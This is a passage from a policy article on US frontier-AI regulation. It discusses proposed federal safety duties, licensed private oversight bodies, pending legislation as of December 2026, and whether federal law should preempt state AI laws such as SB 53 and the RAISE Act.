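The arguments for flexibility are strongest for technical details, such as which test to run or what score should stop a release. They are much weaker against a duty to admit evaluators, list changes to a framework, report accidents and tell the truth, since these duties don't become obsolete when a better model appears. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, have proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private bodies that compete to develop the methods. Companies might then choose the most lenient body, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before 2008, so the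 government would have to oversee the private bodies.

By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither the FRONTIER Act nor Amodei's proposals of November, which would also require risk assessments and audits.

Legislators also have to decide what happens to state laws. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that liability alone gives companies the right incentives. If Congress followed the White House's recommendation, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could lose their force, and American developers would mainly have to worry about lawsuits over deception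 or harm and about Europe's rules.
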